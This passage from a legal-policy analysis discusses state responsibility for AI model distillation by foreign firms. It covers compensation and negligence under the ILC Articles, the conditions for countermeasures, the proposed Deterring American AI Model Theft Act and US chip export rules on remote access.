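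That is a serious difficulty when other firms could have distilled the same model. Suppose F's derivative takes $300 million of sales from State A's developer. Two companies with no connection to State B had also distilled the model, and without F they would have taken $240 million of those sales.

If State B ordered F's copying, State A can claim $300 million. State B will reply that its wrong made the developer only $60 million worse off. This is a good argument, because compensation under Article 36 includes lost profits only insofar as the claimant establishes them. State B cannot reduce the compensation just because another wrongdoer contributed to the same loss, but it can dispute that the developer would have earned the profits claimed.

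If State B only failed to investigate, State A must also prove that an investigation would have stopped F in time. Suppose there was an even chance that it would have. A court that awarded compensation for lost chances would give State A half of $60 million, or $30 million. Under the approach in the Genocide case, State A would get no compensation, because an even chance is not sufficient certainty.

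State A would have a stronger case in Variant 1. Few companies can steal well-guarded weights, so State B cannot easily argue that somebody else would have done it. That argument is easy to make about a chatbot that thousands of resellers offer to the public. The American advisory named six companies, so any one of them, or its government, could more easily argue that the others had already done the damage.

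Even without compensation, State A could still ask for an investigation or an order to take the derivative offline.

### Negligence by State A or its developer

Compensation can shrink further under Article 39 if State A or its developer was careless. Investment tribunals have made large reductions on similar grounds. In *MTD v. Chile* (2004), a Malaysian company bought land for a new town that the zoning rules did not allow. Chile treated the company unfairly by approving the investment, but the tribunal halved the damages because the company failed to protect itself against an obvious business risk.

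If a tribunal put 25 per cent of the blame on a developer for leaving its weights unprotected, a loss of $300 million would become a claim for $225 million.

Negligence is harder to judge in Variant 2. A developer that kept serving an account after identifying it as F's would be careless. It would probably not be careless to leave its answers undistorted, since distorting them to make them less useful for training would also give honest customers a worse product. State A's own laws may matter as well. Just Security describes uncertainty about how far antitrust law lets American developers share information about distillation, so State B could argue that State A had left its own companies unable to warn each other.

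State B might also cite State A's failure to control the weights. The US Commerce Department formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export classification for weights on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The removal is weak evidence of negligence, because a government can object to the theft of a product without restricting its export.

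### Countermeasures against a state

If State B refuses to put matters right, State A may want to take countermeasures by suspending an obligation it owes State B. A 1978 arbitration between the United States and France dealt with such a response. France had stopped Pan Am from using a smaller aircraft for the last part of its flights to Paris, and the United States then moved to suspend some Air France flights. The tribunal held that a state could lawfully respond in this way.

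Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions:

- State B must have committed an internationally wrongful act. State A acts at its own risk, so if it is mistaken about this, its countermeasure is itself unlawful.
- The aim must be to make State B comply, not to punish it. State A may suspend only obligations that it owes to State B, and should as far as possible choose measures it can reverse.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
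- State A must first ask State B to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- State A must suspend the measure if the wrong has stopped and a court with power to bind both sides is considering the dispute. It must end the measure once State B has complied.

States other than the injured one have less freedom to respond. Article 54 does not rule out "lawful measures" by states that share an interest in the obligation, but the International Law Commission deliberately did not decide whether these include countermeasures. So State A's allies could not safely assume they may suspend treaties with State B on State A's behalf.

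In the cross-border example, the conditions bar State A from suspending an obligation it owes to State D in response to copying that State B ordered. If State B's only wrong was a slow investigation, the measure must be proportionate to that delay. If the complaint rests on TRIPS, World Trade Organization rules require State A to take it to dispute settlement rather than decide for itself that State B broke the agreement.

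Sanctions on F are often easier. State A generally owes State B no duty to sell chips to F, let F use its banks or give F's directors visas, so it can withdraw these things without proving that State B did anything wrong. But a trade or investment treaty may protect F's business. China, for example, complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 about American export controls on chips. The United States relies on national security exceptions, and how far a tribunal may review that claim is disputed.

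China is using the word politically when it promises "resolute countermeasures" against American sanctions. In the legal sense, China could take countermeasures only if the sanctions broke an obligation to China. Otherwise it could retaliate only in ways that are lawful in themselves.

### American measures against firms

The main American proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in April 2026. Within 180 days of its passage, the government would have to identify the foreign entities that extract capabilities from American models and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, the government would also have to name the countries they operate from and publish a list of attackers.

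Officials would then vote on whether to add those entities to the Commerce Department's Entity List. The president could also freeze their property, but would not have to.

The bill would require officials to document any material help from governments of "countries of concern". This could produce the detailed public evidence of state involvement that the September advisory lacked. But material help would not make the distillation China's own act, and the bill would not require a finding that China broke international law.

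*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes critics' concerns that the bill relies on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary and change often, making them a poor basis for federal sanctions. The suggested alternative is to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence against each company. This seems a clear improvement, because being publicly listed harms a company immediately and most of the evidence comes from developers who compete with it.

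The bill has made little visible progress since the spring. The Lobby, a site that tracks legislation, records a 43–0 committee vote and lists the House vote as pending (*Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). On 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

Supporters had hoped to attach the model-theft bill to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that leaders in Congress had agreed to attach three export-control bills, all covering chips or chipmaking machines. The model-theft bill is not one of them, though negotiators could still add it separately. A milder bipartisan bill would have the government's standards agency, NIST, develop guidance on distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would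 develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

The administration could act without Congress, but has mostly made threats. Collins's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the administration had held back from adding DeepSeek to the Entity List before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The proposed ground was DeepSeek's support for the Chinese military and intelligence services, not distillation. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). A day later Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*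 (2026).

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the United States had put no Chinese maker of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. Z.AI, one of the six companies in the September advisory, was already on the list, but it had been added in January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu, for helping to modernise China's military.

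The strongest step so far concerns State C. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to the official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The United States does not have to show that Singapore or Malaysia breached any duty, because it can put conditions on the American chips themselves.

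The rule would still not cover most distillation. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power on which an Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Training a 70-billion-weight student on all the exchanges Anthropic reported could be done with 16 H100s, or 2 per cent of the threshold. Those chips would count towards the data centre's total for all its Chinese customers, but an operator with few such customers could rent them to F without exceeding the threshold.
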